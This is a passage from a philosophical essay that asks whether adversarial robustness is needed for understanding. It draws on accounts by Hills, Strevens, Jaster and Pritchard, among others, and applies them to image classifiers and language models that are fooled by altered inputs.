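Some philosophers hold that understanding consists in being able to do certain things, such as explaining, predicting or recognising. On this view, an attack that makes a system fail may bear directly on whether it understands. But the failure alone doesn't show that the system lacks understanding, because nobody who can do something can do it in every circumstance. These philosophers also differ about which tasks a person must manage, and when.

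### Similar but different cases

Alison Hills gives one of the most detailed lists of such tasks. Suppose a loaf of bread rose because the baker added yeast. Someone who merely believes this can repeat it. For Hills, someone who understands why the loaf rose has "cognitive control" over the connection between the yeast and the rising. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six abilities that this involves. In the case of the loaf, the person can:

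- follow someone else's explanation of why it rose
- explain in her own words why it rose
- conclude from the fact that the baker added yeast that the loaf rose, or probably did
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, for example that a loaf without yeast stayed flat
- name the yeast as the reason when she learns that the loaf rose
- give the right explanation in the similar case, for example that the other loaf stayed flat because it had no yeast

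On the most straightforward reading, a person who lacks any of the six abilities does not understand why the loaf rose. Needing all six doesn't mean she must succeed every time she uses them. Hills accepts that people have these abilities by degrees. Her 2016 paper *Understanding why* describes them as things a person can do successfully in the right sort of circumstances, and that qualification would be pointless if the person had to succeed in all circumstances. A defender of worst-case robustness could insist that the right circumstances include the presence of an opponent, but would need a reason from outside Hills's account.

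An opponent has more questions to choose from when he tests the two abilities that involve similar cases. He could ask why a sourdough loaf rose although the baker added no yeast from a packet. Many people who can explain why an ordinary loaf rose couldn't answer, because they don't know that sourdough starter contains wild yeast. If sourdough counts as a similar case, the question exposes a real limit to their abilities. But a curious child could have asked the same question, and these people still understand to some degree why the ordinary loaf rose.

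Philosophers also disagree about whether Hills's abilities go beyond ordinary knowledge. According to Kunihisa Morita, Emily Sullivan argues that people must already use these abilities to know propositions. Morita thinks this is confused, because people acquire the abilities by coming to understand. If Sullivan is right, then on a worst-case reading of Hills, anyone whom an opponent could trick about bread would not even *know* that the loaf rose because of the yeast.

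Henk de Regt thinks scientists can use a theory to understand phenomena only if the theory is intelligible to them, meaning roughly that they can put it to use. His test is whether they can recognise the theory's characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation. For example, a physicist using the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules can see at once that heating a gas in a sealed container makes the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises.

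The word "characteristic" in De Regt's test excludes many questions an opponent could ask. Most gases cool when they expand through a valve at room temperature, but helium warms slightly. A physicist who wrongly guesses that helium cools may still find the kinetic theory of gases intelligible. The test also favours quick qualitative judgement, which is more likely than slow calculation to go wrong on a carefully chosen problem. A worst-case condition would therefore favour someone who can reach answers only by calculating, and such a person lacks the skill De Regt introduced the test to identify.

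### Contexts with an opponent in them

Wilkenfeld's (2013) account in *Understanding as representation manipulability* is more compatible with a robustness condition. On his account, to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. A commuter with a mental map of the subway can remove a closed junction from it and work out another route. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account requires that the person be able to do this in counterfactual situations that are salient in the context. A student may therefore count as understanding history in an introductory class but not in a room with a panel of experts.

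A context could also make attacks salient. Suppose a program reads road signs for driverless cars in a city where vandals put stickers on signs to confuse such programs. Signs with stickers matter to the car's engineers, so if the program fails on them, Wilkenfeld could deny that it understands road signs in that context, even though it may understand them well enough for a museum cataloguing its collection. His account can therefore require some adversarial robustness for understanding, but only against attacks that are salient in the context.

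However, it is strange for the program to lose its understanding when it moves from the museum to the street, since nothing inside it has changed. J. Adam Carter makes a similar objection about the history student. He argues that a more demanding environment is a reason to attribute a lower degree of understanding rather than none. If he is right, the stickers show that the program understands road signs less well than a driver needs it to.

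The stickers may also interfere with something other than the ability Wilkenfeld requires, which is to mentally manipulate a representation that the person already has. If someone gives the commuter a forged subway map, her representation is wrong from the start, but she may still use it to plan flawless routes through stations that don't exist. Wilkenfeld's account partly covers this case, because the ability includes correcting minor mistakes in one's representation. We could fairly expect the commuter to notice that one line on the forged map crosses the river where there is no bridge, but not to notice every error that a skilled forger might introduce.

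Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context‑Sensitivity to Interests*, goes further and drops the requirement that the representation be accurate. On this account, understanding depends on whether a person can manipulate the representation to satisfy the interests that are salient in the context. Robustness would then matter a great deal to someone concerned with safety in a city where vandalism is common, but hardly at all to someone sorting holiday photographs.

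### Counting correct answers

An adversarial attack most weakens a claim to understanding when understanding is judged only by performance. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski come close to this view in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*. As Verreault-Julien (2019) summarises their position in *Understanding With Models*, understanding consists in knowing dependence relations and being able to use this knowledge to answer "what if" questions, and the key criterion for attributing it is how well someone actually performs. They emphasise performance because people often feel that they understand when they don't, and because scientists do much of their thinking with models and other external aids. As a rough measure, Ylikoski proposes in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* that a person understands better the more questions she can answer and the more diverse they are.

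If performance is all that matters, we can't excuse a failure by saying that the system had the ability but couldn't use it. But a failure only lowers the count. Suppose the 100 questions on which rewording cut Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's accuracy to 76% had all been "what if" questions about a single subject. The model scores 100 if it only has to get the original wording of each question right, but at most 76 if it has to get every fair rewording right too, and a more thorough attacker might lower that further. Ylikoski's measure doesn't specify which score to use. It calls for diverse questions, but a reworded question isn't a new question about the subject.

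Verreault-Julien thinks that Kuorikoski and Ylikoski put too much weight on actual performance and so can't properly separate real understanding from the illusion of it. He argues that the ability to understand is a disposition, so it concerns what a person would do and not just what she does. In an example from Christoph Kelp, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a being knows everything, including what follows from what, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. Kelp uses the example against accounts like Wilkenfeld's, but it is a bigger problem for any account that measures understanding by counting correct answers, because this being gives none.

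Verreault-Julien keeps the measure but proposes that Kuorikoski and Ylikoski have told us when to *attribute* understanding, not what understanding is. This fits Ylikoski's own description of the ways people demonstrate understanding as criteria for attributing it to each other. Similarly, Höhl writes in *Scientific Understanding* that, judging from conversations with educators, they try to determine whether pupils have understood something without any clear idea of what understanding is. If Verreault-Julien is right, a successful adversarial attack is only evidence against understanding, like a bad result in an unusually hard exam.

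### Two students who learned by rote

None of these accounts covers recognition, which is what an image classifier does, in much detail. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) argues that a person grasps a property just to the extent that she can recognise its instances. He takes understanding why something happens to be grasping a correct explanation of it, which requires grasping the properties that appear in the explanation. Mislabelling photographs of animals would then bear on how well one understands biology. For example, an explanation of why dogs have such a keen sense of smell is about dogs, so on his account someone who couldn't recognise dogs at all could hardly get much understanding from it.

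He motivates the account with two students. One is studying biology and has to work out how quickly genetic variants die out by chance in a population. The simplest models assume that all the animals are equally likely to mate with each other. When this assumption is false, biologists often keep it and enter a smaller number of animals to compensate, which they call the effective population. For a herd with $N_m$ breeding males and $N_f$ breeding females, a standard formula is

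$$N_e=\frac{4N_mN_f}{N_m+N_f}$$

With 10 males and 90 females, this gives $4\times 10\times 90/100=36$. The herd of 100 loses genetic variants about as fast as an idealised herd of 36.

The student has memorised formulas like this one, along with the conditions for using each, and gets the right answer in any straightforward case. But he doesn't know why he should ever enter a number other than the actual size of the herd. If the herd shrinks from 100 animals in one generation to 10 in the next, the number to enter is about 18, the harmonic mean of 100 and 10. Unless he has memorised a formula for herds that change size, he won't know how to work that out.

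The other student is learning Newtonian physics and wants to explain why a block slides down a frictionless slope. Gravity pulls the block straight down, and the slope pushes back at a right angle to its own surface. If the block weighs 10 newtons and the slope is at 30 degrees, the push is about 8.7 newtons, and the two forces add up to 5 newtons along the slope. Beginners tend to leave out the push because the slope doesn't seem to be doing anything. This student has learned by practice to draw it correctly, but only in a few simple setups. Strevens says she reliably answers any exam question about inclined planes but still doesn't fully grasp this kind of force.

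Even if an examiner tried to make her fail by changing the angle of the slope or describing the block in a confusing way, she would still get inclined-plane problems right. But she might fail an ordinary question about a ladder leaning against a wall. She is robust, but only within a small range of problems. Strevens thinks she acquires a wider range when the idea "clicks" and she can place such forces more or less accurately in an unlimited variety of situations. "More or less" suggests that he doesn't require perfection, and he later says explicitly that people who grasp a causal structure recognise it "not infallibly, of course".

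### Recognising a dog in an altered photograph

Strevens measures grasp by accuracy and scope. A person better grasps what it is to be a dog if she can tell dogs from other things more reliably, and for a greater variety of dogs. A dog counts fully towards scope if she has some method of recognising it that works in *some* circumstance. Strevens says that scope doesn't depend on the variety of conditions in which she can recognise the dog, such as fog, poor light or altered pixels.

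We can put this in symbols. Let $d$ be a dog, let $C$ be the set of circumstances in which someone might present it, and let $f(d,c)$ be the recogniser's answer in circumstance $c$. Provided that the answer comes from a real method and not from luck, the dog counts towards scope if

$$\exists\, c\in C:\; f(d,c)=\text{dog}$$

which means that the recogniser is right in at least one circumstance. Worst-case robustness would require that

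$$\forall\, c\in C:\; f(d,c)=\text{dog}$$

so that the recogniser is right in all of them. Now suppose that a classifier labels an ordinary photograph of a spaniel "dog" and labels the same photograph "ostrich" after an attacker has altered it. Because the classifier recognised the spaniel in the ordinary photograph, the spaniel counts towards its scope, and the failure on the altered photograph takes nothing away.

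Strevens's own example is even closer to an attack than he suggests. He admits that he may be unable to tell forged artworks from real ones in a gallery. He argues that he still grasps what a forgery is, because he could recognise any forgery if he watched the forger make it, and it doesn't matter that he will probably never have the chance. But forgeries are made to deceive the people who look at them, so in this example an opponent defeats his ability to recognise them, and he concludes that he has lost none of his grasp.

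A defender of robustness would do better to appeal to accuracy. Most of us recognise dogs by signs such as their looks and behaviour, and Strevens says that a sign gives us firm grasp if it is reliable enough "in both actual and counterfactual circumstances". The signs a classifier uses are unreliable when an attacker has altered the photograph. But Strevens also discusses flamingos, which are pink because of their diet and are often white when young or captive. He thinks that knowing flamingos are pink adds only a little to our grasp of what they are, because so many actual and possible flamingos aren't pink. This suggests that a sign attackers can easily disturb would contribute less to grasp, but would still contribute something. Even that may concede too much to the defender of robustness, because a white flamingo lacks the usual sign, whereas the spaniel in the altered photograph looks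 just like any other spaniel.

Strevens also notes that having several ways to recognise the same thing may improve accuracy. A classifier that used both a dog's fur and its outline might still be right when someone altered the fur's pattern. If training on adversarial pictures had this effect, it could improve the classifier's grasp of dogs. But in Bunzel's comparison, robust classifiers were on average less accurate on ordinary pictures, so by Strevens's standard such training might weaken a classifier's grasp of dogs.

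Some readers may find his treatment of scope too generous. A classifier might reliably tell dogs from other animals on grass but give no answer anywhere else. Every dog could in principle stand on a lawn, so on his account this classifier has as much scope as one that also recognises dogs on beaches and sofas. If that seems wrong, we could require success in ordinary conditions, which would rule out the first classifier without requiring success in the worst conditions an opponent could devise.

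An adversary can expose a more serious gap in a classifier's scope by finding new kinds of dog than by altering photographs of familiar ones. Strevens counts merely possible instances towards scope, including fictional breeds, because anthropologists who grasp what a hunter-gatherer society is could recognise many more such societies than the few that still exist. Suppose someone searches an image generator, as Reznik and colleagues did, and finds a strange but unmistakable kind of dog that the classifier fails to recognise in any pose or light. A random sample of dogs might never have revealed this gap in its scope, so adversarial search can provide evidence about grasp that ordinary testing doesn't. But the classifier still recognises many other dogs, so the gap lowers its degree of grasp without removing it.

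### Unaided recognition and rote recognition

Strevens also requires that people be able to recognise things "in the wild", by which he means without help from others, not against adversaries. His example is the "scanners" whom physicists hired after the Second World War to search photographs of particle collisions. A talented scanner could reliably spot a proton's track without knowing what a proton was. Strevens denies that this skill adds to the scanner's grasp, because the scanner depended on physicists to prepare the photographs. He allows people to learn from others how to recognise something, provided they can then do it alone.

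We could doubt that an image classifier recognises dogs unaided, even if no attack had ever worked, because a person usually has to find the dog, point the camera and pass the picture to the program. In this respect the classifier is like a scanner. Its reliance on people to label its training pictures doesn't matter, since dog-lovers also learned from others what dogs look like. A robot that looked for dogs with its own camera would come closer to recognising them unaided, however easy it was to fool.

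Strevens revises his account to deal with people who recognise things by rote. Suppose mathematicians call a prime number between 15 and 30 a "thrime". They tell a novice that the word stands for a mathematical property and that the thrimes are 17, 19, 23 and 29, but not what the property is. The novice can now identify every thrime but has little idea what a thrime is. Similarly, professional chicken sexers can tell male chicks from female ones by tiny differences they are barely aware of, but this skill isn't what gives them their grasp of what it is to be male or female. Strevens concludes that a skill counts towards grasping a property only to the extent that whatever lets someone recognise the property also lets her think about it.

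The novice's list is correct for every number, so it meets a worst-case condition, but it gives the novice hardly any grasp. Robustness is therefore not sufficient for grasp on this account, just as it isn't necessary.

The revision also suggests that an attack may matter more for some models than for others. If a simple image classifier can represent dogs at all, it presumably does so with the same weights it uses to sort photographs, so sorting errors bear directly on its grasp of what a dog is. A model like GPT-5 accepts both text and images, and its ability to represent dogs may come mostly from text. If so, it would resemble the chicken sexers, whose grasp doesn't come from their skill with chicks, and pictures that fool it would show little about how well it grasps what a dog is.

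Even a classifier with an excellent grasp of dogs would have taken only the first step toward understanding them. Strevens describes a child who has just learned the definition of a prime number and can do almost nothing with it except check whether a number is prime. He says that she firmly grasps what a prime is, although she doesn't understand the role of primes among the other numbers. He disagrees here with Hills, who thinks that being able to use information matters as well as being able to detect it.

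### How the accounts compare

None of these philosophers requires success in every case. Strevens comes closest to discussing an attack with his example of the forged artworks, which counts against a robustness condition.

| Account | Cases that matter | How much success | Deception or attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hills | The case itself and similar ones | All six abilities, but each by degrees | Not in her list |
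| De Regt | A theory's characteristic qualitative consequences | Partial, since uncharacteristic consequences don't count | Not in his test |
| Wilkenfeld | Counterfactual situations salient in the context | Enough for the context | Not in his definition, though a context could make attacks salient |
| Kuorikoski and Ylikoski | "What if" questions | Partial, and better with more, and more diverse, questions | Not in their measure |
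| Strevens | Actual and possible instances, each in at least one circumstance | Partial, by accuracy and scope | Forgeries, where failing to spot them in a gallery costs no grasp |

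## Does a hostile environment remove understanding or only block its use?

Hiding a student's glasses before a physics exam will lower her grade without making her worse at physics, while a serious head injury might actually make her worse at it. If understanding consists at least partly in abilities, we have to ask whether an adversarial input is more like the hidden glasses or the injury. Philosophers have long debated when a failure means that someone lacks an ability, mainly to work out whether people could ever have acted otherwise.

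### Succeeding if one tried

According to an old view, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, calls this the simple conditional analysis and traces it to David Hume and G. E. Moore. Some versions replace trying with choosing or intending. A related view holds that abilities are dispositions to do what one intends, and *Are Abilities Dispositions?* traces it to Moore as well.

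A good darts player whose rival bumps her arm whenever she throws would miss if she tried, so the simple conditional analysis of ability implies that she can't hit the board. Most of us would say that she can and that the rival is stopping her. Similarly, if an attacker has altered a photograph of a spaniel and an image classifier labels it "ostrich", the analysis implies that the classifier can't recognise the spaniel. We learn little from this about adversarial inputs in particular, because the analysis doesn't distinguish lacking an ability from being prevented from using it.

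Jaster also objects that the analysis doesn't allow for degrees of ability. Under it, a player either would hit the board or wouldn't, but some players are clearly better than others.

### Success in enough situations

Jaster's alternative keeps the link between intending and succeeding but looks at many possible situations. To find out whether a darts player can hit the bull's eye, we consider the relevant possible situations in which she means to hit it. She has the ability if she succeeds in a large enough share of them, and otherwise she lacks it. If $I$ is the set of those situations and $S$ is the set of those in which she succeeds, her "modal success rate" is

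$$v=\frac{|S|}{|I|}$$

This differs from her track record, which covers only throws she has actually made. A beginner who hits the bull's eye with the only two darts she ever throws has a perfect track record but a very low modal success rate. Jaster later refines the formula by giving some situations more weight than others.

A classifier has no intentions, but Jaster also covers abilities that don't need them, such as smelling and digesting. For these, a trigger takes the place of the intention, and a classifier's trigger could be receiving a picture.

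Which situations are relevant, and what proportion is high enough, both depend on the context. Take the network that Salvatore and colleagues tested, with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 0% under attack, and the best robust classifier in Bunzel's comparison, with 93.6% and 75.28%. Suppose that an attacker has altered a share $q$ of the pictures in the relevant situations. If we count all these situations equally and treat the two attack results as comparable, the success rates in per cent are

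$$v_{\text{ordinary}}=94.78\,(1-q)\qquad v_{\text{robust}}=93.6\,(1-q)+75.28\,q$$

The ordinary network is slightly better at recognising things when $q$, the share of relevant pictures that are adversarial, is below about 1.5%, and the robust network is better when it is higher. At 10%, the ordinary network's rate is 85.3% and the robust network's is 91.8%.

Jaster's account also suggests an answer to whether an attack removes an ability or blocks it. We judge a general ability by counting every situation in which the person herself is the same, whatever her surroundings, and a more specific ability by counting only those in which some of her surroundings are the same too. The darts player has the general ability to hit the board but lacks the specific ability to hit it while her rival is bumping her arm. Likewise, the ordinary network has the general ability to recognise dogs and loses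 only the specific ability to recognise them while an attacker is choosing the pixels.

This account would require worst-case robustness only if attacks counted as relevant in every context and the required proportion were 100%, a standard by which no darts player can hit the bull's eye.

### Skill, condition and situation

Ernest Sosa divides a competence into three parts, which he illustrates with driving. A good driver keeps her skill even when she is asleep. To drive well, she must also be in the right condition (awake and sober, for example) and in the right situation (at the wheel of a car on a road that isn't icy). If she skids on ice, we don't usually conclude that she can't drive.

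An attack on a picture changes the network's input but not its weights, so nothing in the network corresponds to a driver being drunk. The altered pixels are therefore either a bad situation, like ice, or a test that reveals a fault in the network's skill. The attack resembles ice in that it changes only external conditions, but almost every driver has trouble on ice, whereas people can easily see the spaniel in the altered photograph.

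A better comparison might be a driver who swerves whenever she passes a yellow mailbox. Roads with yellow mailboxes are bad for her only because of a flaw in how she drives. If she drives well everywhere else, we would still say she has driving skill, but with a strange gap in it. How much the gap matters depends on how many yellow mailboxes there are.

### The packed glass

A wine glass is fragile, meaning roughly that it is disposed to break when dropped. If we wrap it in packing foam, it will survive a fall but is still just as fragile. Philosophers call the foam a mask because it stops the disposition from showing without removing it. An antidote likewise masks a poison's disposition to cause harm.

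A "fink" changes the disposition itself at the moment of testing. In an example from David Lewis, a sorcerer protects a fragile glass by standing ready to alter its microscopic structure as soon as anyone strikes it. In C. B. Martin's original example from 1994, which *Minkish dispositions* discusses, the fink adds a disposition instead of removing one. A wire is dead, but a device will make it live as soon as a conductor touches it. Current *would* flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire isn't live now. Such examples persuaded Lewis and many others that dispositions aren't simply facts about what would happen under a test.

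An adversarial picture doesn't alter any of the network's weights, so it isn't a fink. It looks more like a mask, because the network labels the spaniel "dog" again if we restore the original pixels, just as the glass breaks if we drop it without the foam.

However, the same foam would protect any fragile glass, while an altered photograph of a spaniel fools only some viewers. The attack depends on a weakness inside the network.

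### Weaknesses inside the system

Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be part of the thing whose disposition it masks. Lauren Ashwell argues in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) that it can. In one example, a poisonous berry has a skin that nobody can digest, so people can swallow the berry whole without harm. The skin is part of the berry, but it seems natural to call the berry poisonous even before anyone peels it. Ashwell argues that if we accept masks, and think that typical dispositions depend only on what an object is like in itself, we should accept internal masks too.

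Opponents reply that an object isn't disposed to do something if its own lasting features prevent it. The same issue comes up in a debate about what it is to follow a rule. Most people make mistakes when they add very long numbers. We could say that they are disposed to add correctly and that their limited memory masks this disposition. But a person's limited memory is a permanent part of her, so perhaps it helps determine what she is disposed to do. By the same reasoning, a network's weakness to adversarial inputs, which has been there since training, helps determine what the network is disposed to do.

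We also risk attributing dispositions too readily. A rubber ball will shatter if we make it cold enough, but we don't say that a ball at room temperature is fragile and that its warmth is masking the fragility. Similarly, engineers could make almost any network label dogs correctly by changing enough of its weights, but this wouldn't show that the network could recognise dogs all along.

The two sides can still agree about ordinary photographs. The berry's skin makes it harmless to nearly everyone who swallows it whole, so we have to peel it before the poison does anything. The ordinary network, by contrast, already labels most pictures correctly without any changes. Its weakness causes additional failures only when somebody supplies the right pixels from outside. An attack is like an antidote, which also comes from outside but works only because of the structure of the poison's molecules.

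The dispute matters more for the bolder claim that the network can recognise dogs even in altered photographs, but its own weakness masks this ability. That claim is too generous, for the same reason that it is wrong to call the rubber ball fragile. Engineers would have to change the network's weights through further training before it could reliably recognise dogs in those photographs.

### Competence and performance

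Psychologists make a similar distinction between competence and performance, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, and anxiety can make a competent student perform badly. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models and cites a 2026 work by Millière and Rathkopf on the bias of holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet either.

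Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers use the distinction between competence and performance to explain away a model's successes but rarely its failures. In one of their examples, researchers tested whether models were sensitive to grammar by asking them which of two sentences was better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". The models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to each sentence. Another study found that people outperformed models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice and the models had not. With a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

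These failures disappeared when researchers asked in a more suitable way or gave more help. An adversarial attack is closer to what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic interference, in which one process inside a network disrupts another. In one example, researchers trained a network on addition in which numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept disrupting its performance until further training removed them. Millière and Rathkopf count the competence as already present before then, so in effect they accept that something inside a system can mask its competence.

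They also give a test for whether such a failure should count against a system's competence. We ask whether the cause lies in the parts that explain the system's success when things go well. If it lies in other parts, the failure is not evidence that the system lacks the competence.

The defense that a hostile environment only blocks the use of understanding doesn't apply to the toy classifier with 10,000 inputs. The attacker defeats it by pushing each input against the same weights that give it the right answers, and nothing else in the classifier interferes. The test gives no clear result yet for deep networks, because researchers don't agree on why the attacks work.

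But a failure that depends on the same mechanism as success doesn't have to mean that the competence is missing. A compass points north because its needle is magnetised, and a nearby magnet can make it point the wrong way by acting on that same property. We would still say that the compass can show which way is north, and that we should move the magnet away.

Some recent tests also separate what a model can do from how easily it is misled. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) covers tasks that depend on earlier tasks, as comparing two values in a chart depends on reading them. A model's "intrinsic capability" is how often it succeeds at the later task when given correct results for the earlier ones. Its "resilience capability" is how well it does when given false results. A model that scored 90% on the first measure and 20% on the second would be good at comparing values but very bad at ignoring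 a wrong reading.

Other definitions leave less room for such a model. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability only if its average performance stays well above a baseline and is robust to minor changes in the meaning of the query and prompt. This definition requires some robustness, but it does not mention an opponent who picks the changes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability by consistent behaviour across groups of similar cases, because a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or a scoring program that misread the answer. Such errors would not explain an attack that works on every picture. If we put the attacked pictures in their own group, the ordinary network consistently fails on that group and does well on the others.

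### What a model is trying to do

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the simple conditional analysis to machines. They imagine a vase expert, Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin doesn't lose this ability when the lights are low, so failing under one set of bad conditions can't show that he lacks it. But if he had only memorised which of the test vases were forgeries, a perfect score wouldn't show that he had it.

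Harding and Sharadin hold that a model has a capability if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. Being directed at the task takes the place of trying, and they suggest testing for it by changing the input. If a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24, and stay the same when the question asks for "the sum of" 23 and 34. A model instructed to always output 57 also answers the original question correctly, but it fails the first test.

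An adversarial change to a photograph of a spaniel is irrelevant in the same way as the rewording, because the photograph still shows a spaniel. If testers could use any irrelevant change, nearly every correct answer from the ordinary network would fail the test, because some small alteration would have changed it. None of those answers would count as directed at recognising dogs, so the network could not have that capability. The test would therefore make worst-case robustness a condition for having any capability.

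Harding and Sharadin avoid this by allowing only changes that the model could meet where people use it. Whether attacks count against a model then depends on its setting, much as it does for Wilkenfeld. The test is also only one way to judge what best explains an output. There is an obvious rival explanation for the model with instructions to say 57. But if a classifier is right about most dogs and wrong after an attack, "it recognises dogs, but small changes can disrupt this" may well be a better explanation than any rival that doesn't mention dogs.

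Failure in a hostile environment sometimes has a good explanation other than a blocked ability. The language model BERT seemed able to judge whether one sentence follows from another, until researchers wrote examples in which simple shortcuts, such as looking for shared words, gave the wrong answer. Its performance fell, and the researchers concluded that much of its earlier success had come from the shortcuts. The new examples exposed that reliance rather than blocking an ability.

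Harding and Sharadin also distinguish a generic capability from one specific to a deployment. If a perfect filter stops every harmful output, the model keeps its generic capability to produce such outputs, which the filter masks, but lacks the capability as deployed. Similarly, a network whose pictures all pass through an attacker's hands would keep its generic capability but lack the deployed one. It is also possible to have a capability in one deployment without having it generically. An auctioneer could employ Kevin to spot forgeries among vases he has already memorised, even if he couldn't do so anywhere else.

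### A county of fake barns

An opponent can also surround someone with traps that she happens to avoid. Epistemologists treat this as a kind of luck and have proposed two conditions to explain why luck can prevent a true belief from being knowledge. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not hold it if it were false. It is *safe* if it could not easily have been false, given how she formed it.

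Sosa gives an example of a belief that is safe but not sensitive. A tenant drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. If the bag had snagged on the way down, she would still have believed this, so her belief isn't sensitive. But bags almost never snag in this chute, so her belief is safe.

The strictest form of safety requires a belief to be true in every nearby situation in which the person forms it in the same way. A looser form allows a few exceptions. The choice between them resembles the choice between worst-case and average-case robustness, except that remote situations don't count at all. An attacker could probably alter almost any photograph in a way that causes the network to give a wrong answer, but if no attacker is around, these altered photographs are remote possibilities and don't make the network's correct answers unsafe.

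In an example from Carl Ginet and Alvin Goldman, a man drives through countryside with many barn façades that look exactly like barns from the road. By chance he looks at a real barn and believes, correctly, that it is one. His belief isn't safe, because he could easily have been looking at a façade and would still have believed it was a barn. Many philosophers conclude that he doesn't know he is looking at a barn, although nothing is wrong with his eyes or with this barn.

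### The history book and the fire officer

Jonathan Kvanvig argues that understanding can survive the kind of luck that rules out knowledge. He imagines someone who reads a book about the Comanche, who dominated the southern plains of North America from the late 17th to the late 19th century. Everything she comes to believe is true, and she can correctly answer all the relevant questions, such as what part horsemanship played. Kvanvig thinks she understands this history even if her beliefs are true only by luck. In his view, her understanding depends on grasping how the information fits together.

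Duncan Pritchard replies that the verdict depends on the kind of luck involved. If the book's author did no research and filled it with rumours that all happened to be true, Pritchard thinks the reader doesn't understand the history. But suppose a careful scholar wrote the book, while every other book on the shelf is full of rumours and the reader could easily have picked one of those. Pritchard thinks she still understands, because she was lucky only in her environment and nothing went wrong between the facts and her beliefs.

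In Pritchard's example, the owner of a burned house asks a fire officer why it burned down and learns that the cause was faulty wiring. The officer is genuine, but everyone else nearby is dressed as a fire officer and would have told the owner a false story. Pritchard thinks that the owner now understands why the house burned down, even though he doesn't know why. If the owner had asked one of the people in costume and heard the right answer by chance, Pritchard would say that the owner didn't understand.

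In both versions the owner ends up with the same true explanation, and he may reason equally well about wiring and fires. So Pritchard doesn't judge understanding only by the abilities a person has at the end. He also considers how the person got the explanation, but not whether they could easily have got a false one instead.

### Replies to Kvanvig and Pritchard

Not everyone accepts that luck can leave a person with understanding but not knowledge, or the reverse. Grimm's 2006 paper covers two kinds of luck, an unreliable source and a reliable source that the reader might easily have missed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the paper concludes that a person in either case has both understanding and knowledge or has neither.

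In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm still denies that the examples separate understanding from knowledge, but for a different reason. When we ask whether someone understands, we seem to care mainly about whether she can see what depends on what, and less about how she gained that ability. The same is true of some kinds of knowledge. Grimm suggests that if Paul can repair a computer, he knows how to repair it, even if he learned how by luck. So perhaps the reader with the lucky book understands why the Comanche dominated the plains, and also knows the cause in the sense that matters for understanding.

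Kareem Khalifa argues that understanding why something happened requires true beliefs about what explains it, formed through a reliable ability to evaluate explanations. The owner of the burned house is a hard case for this requirement. His habit of trusting people in uniform serves him well on an ordinary street but would nearly always mislead him on this one. He may meet the requirement if "reliable" means reliable on an ordinary street, but not if it means reliable here and now. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about whether a person in a bad environment can distinguish between explanations.

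Khalifa also proposes that we measure understanding by how closely it approaches the benefits of knowing a good and correct explanation. He could then say that the owner understands the fire to some degree, but less well than someone who knows why it happened. On this view, a hostile environment would reduce the owner's understanding without removing it.

Others tolerate more luck than Pritchard does. Yasha Rohwer notes that in Pritchard's example of the person in costume, *all* the information comes from a bad source. She argues that people can understand something by combining information from several sources, even if some of it comes from a bad source and is true only by luck. Kevin Morris also defends lucky understanding and thinks readers can gain understanding from an author who has none. Neither argument makes understanding depend on whether an opponent could have deceived the person.

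### Traps that a system doesn't meet

Suppose vandals have put misleading stickers on thousands of road signs in a city. A car's program would misread these signs, but by chance none are on its route, and it reads every sign it passes correctly. If Pritchard is right about the fire officer, the stickers elsewhere don't take away any understanding the program has, because the signs it reads are genuine and nothing interferes with its reading of them.

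Even Grimm's earlier view gives us little reason to say otherwise. In the cases of the book and the fire officer, luck affects how a person *acquires* her understanding. The program acquired whatever grasp of road signs it has during training, perhaps before the vandalism began. Luck affects only whether it reads today's signs correctly.

A closer parallel to the lucky reader would involve the program's training. Suppose engineers download a collection of pictures from a website where attackers have tampered with all the other collections, so the engineers could easily have chosen a bad one. Someone who thinks that environmental luck spoils understanding might say that the resulting program doesn't understand road signs. But this luck has nothing to do with the program's vulnerability to stickers, because a program with the same weights and a secure source of pictures would be exactly as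 easy to fool.

### Traps that it meets

Suppose the owner of the burned house speaks to someone in costume, who falsely tells him that an arsonist did it. He believes this, so he doesn't understand why his house burned down, even if the deception was skilful enough to fool anyone. Kvanvig's and Pritchard's examples don't show otherwise, because they are all of people who end up with the right explanation.

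But his failure to understand concerns this one fire. An experienced fire investigator might also blame an arsonist if somebody had planted petrol cans in the ruins. She wouldn't understand why this house burned down either, but she would still understand how faulty wiring starts fires, and she might well explain the next fire correctly. A successful deception can deprive someone of understanding-why in a particular case without changing her objectual understanding of the subject.

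A language model might blame an arsonist for a fire only when someone rewords the question. In that conversation it has the wrong explanation, but it doesn't follow that the model fails to understand fires, or even this fire when someone asks about it plainly. A person who accepts a false story usually goes on believing it, whereas the model's mistake ends with the conversation if its weights stay fixed and it keeps no record of what was said.

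A persistent opponent could make such failures permanent. Suppose the investigator moves to a town where criminals stage every fire so cleverly that she never finds the true cause. She would not understand any fire there, and the town would have good reason to hire someone else. But anyone who concluded that she no longer understood fires in general would have to explain how she could regain that understanding just by moving away.

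## What do accounts of understanding written for AI systems require?

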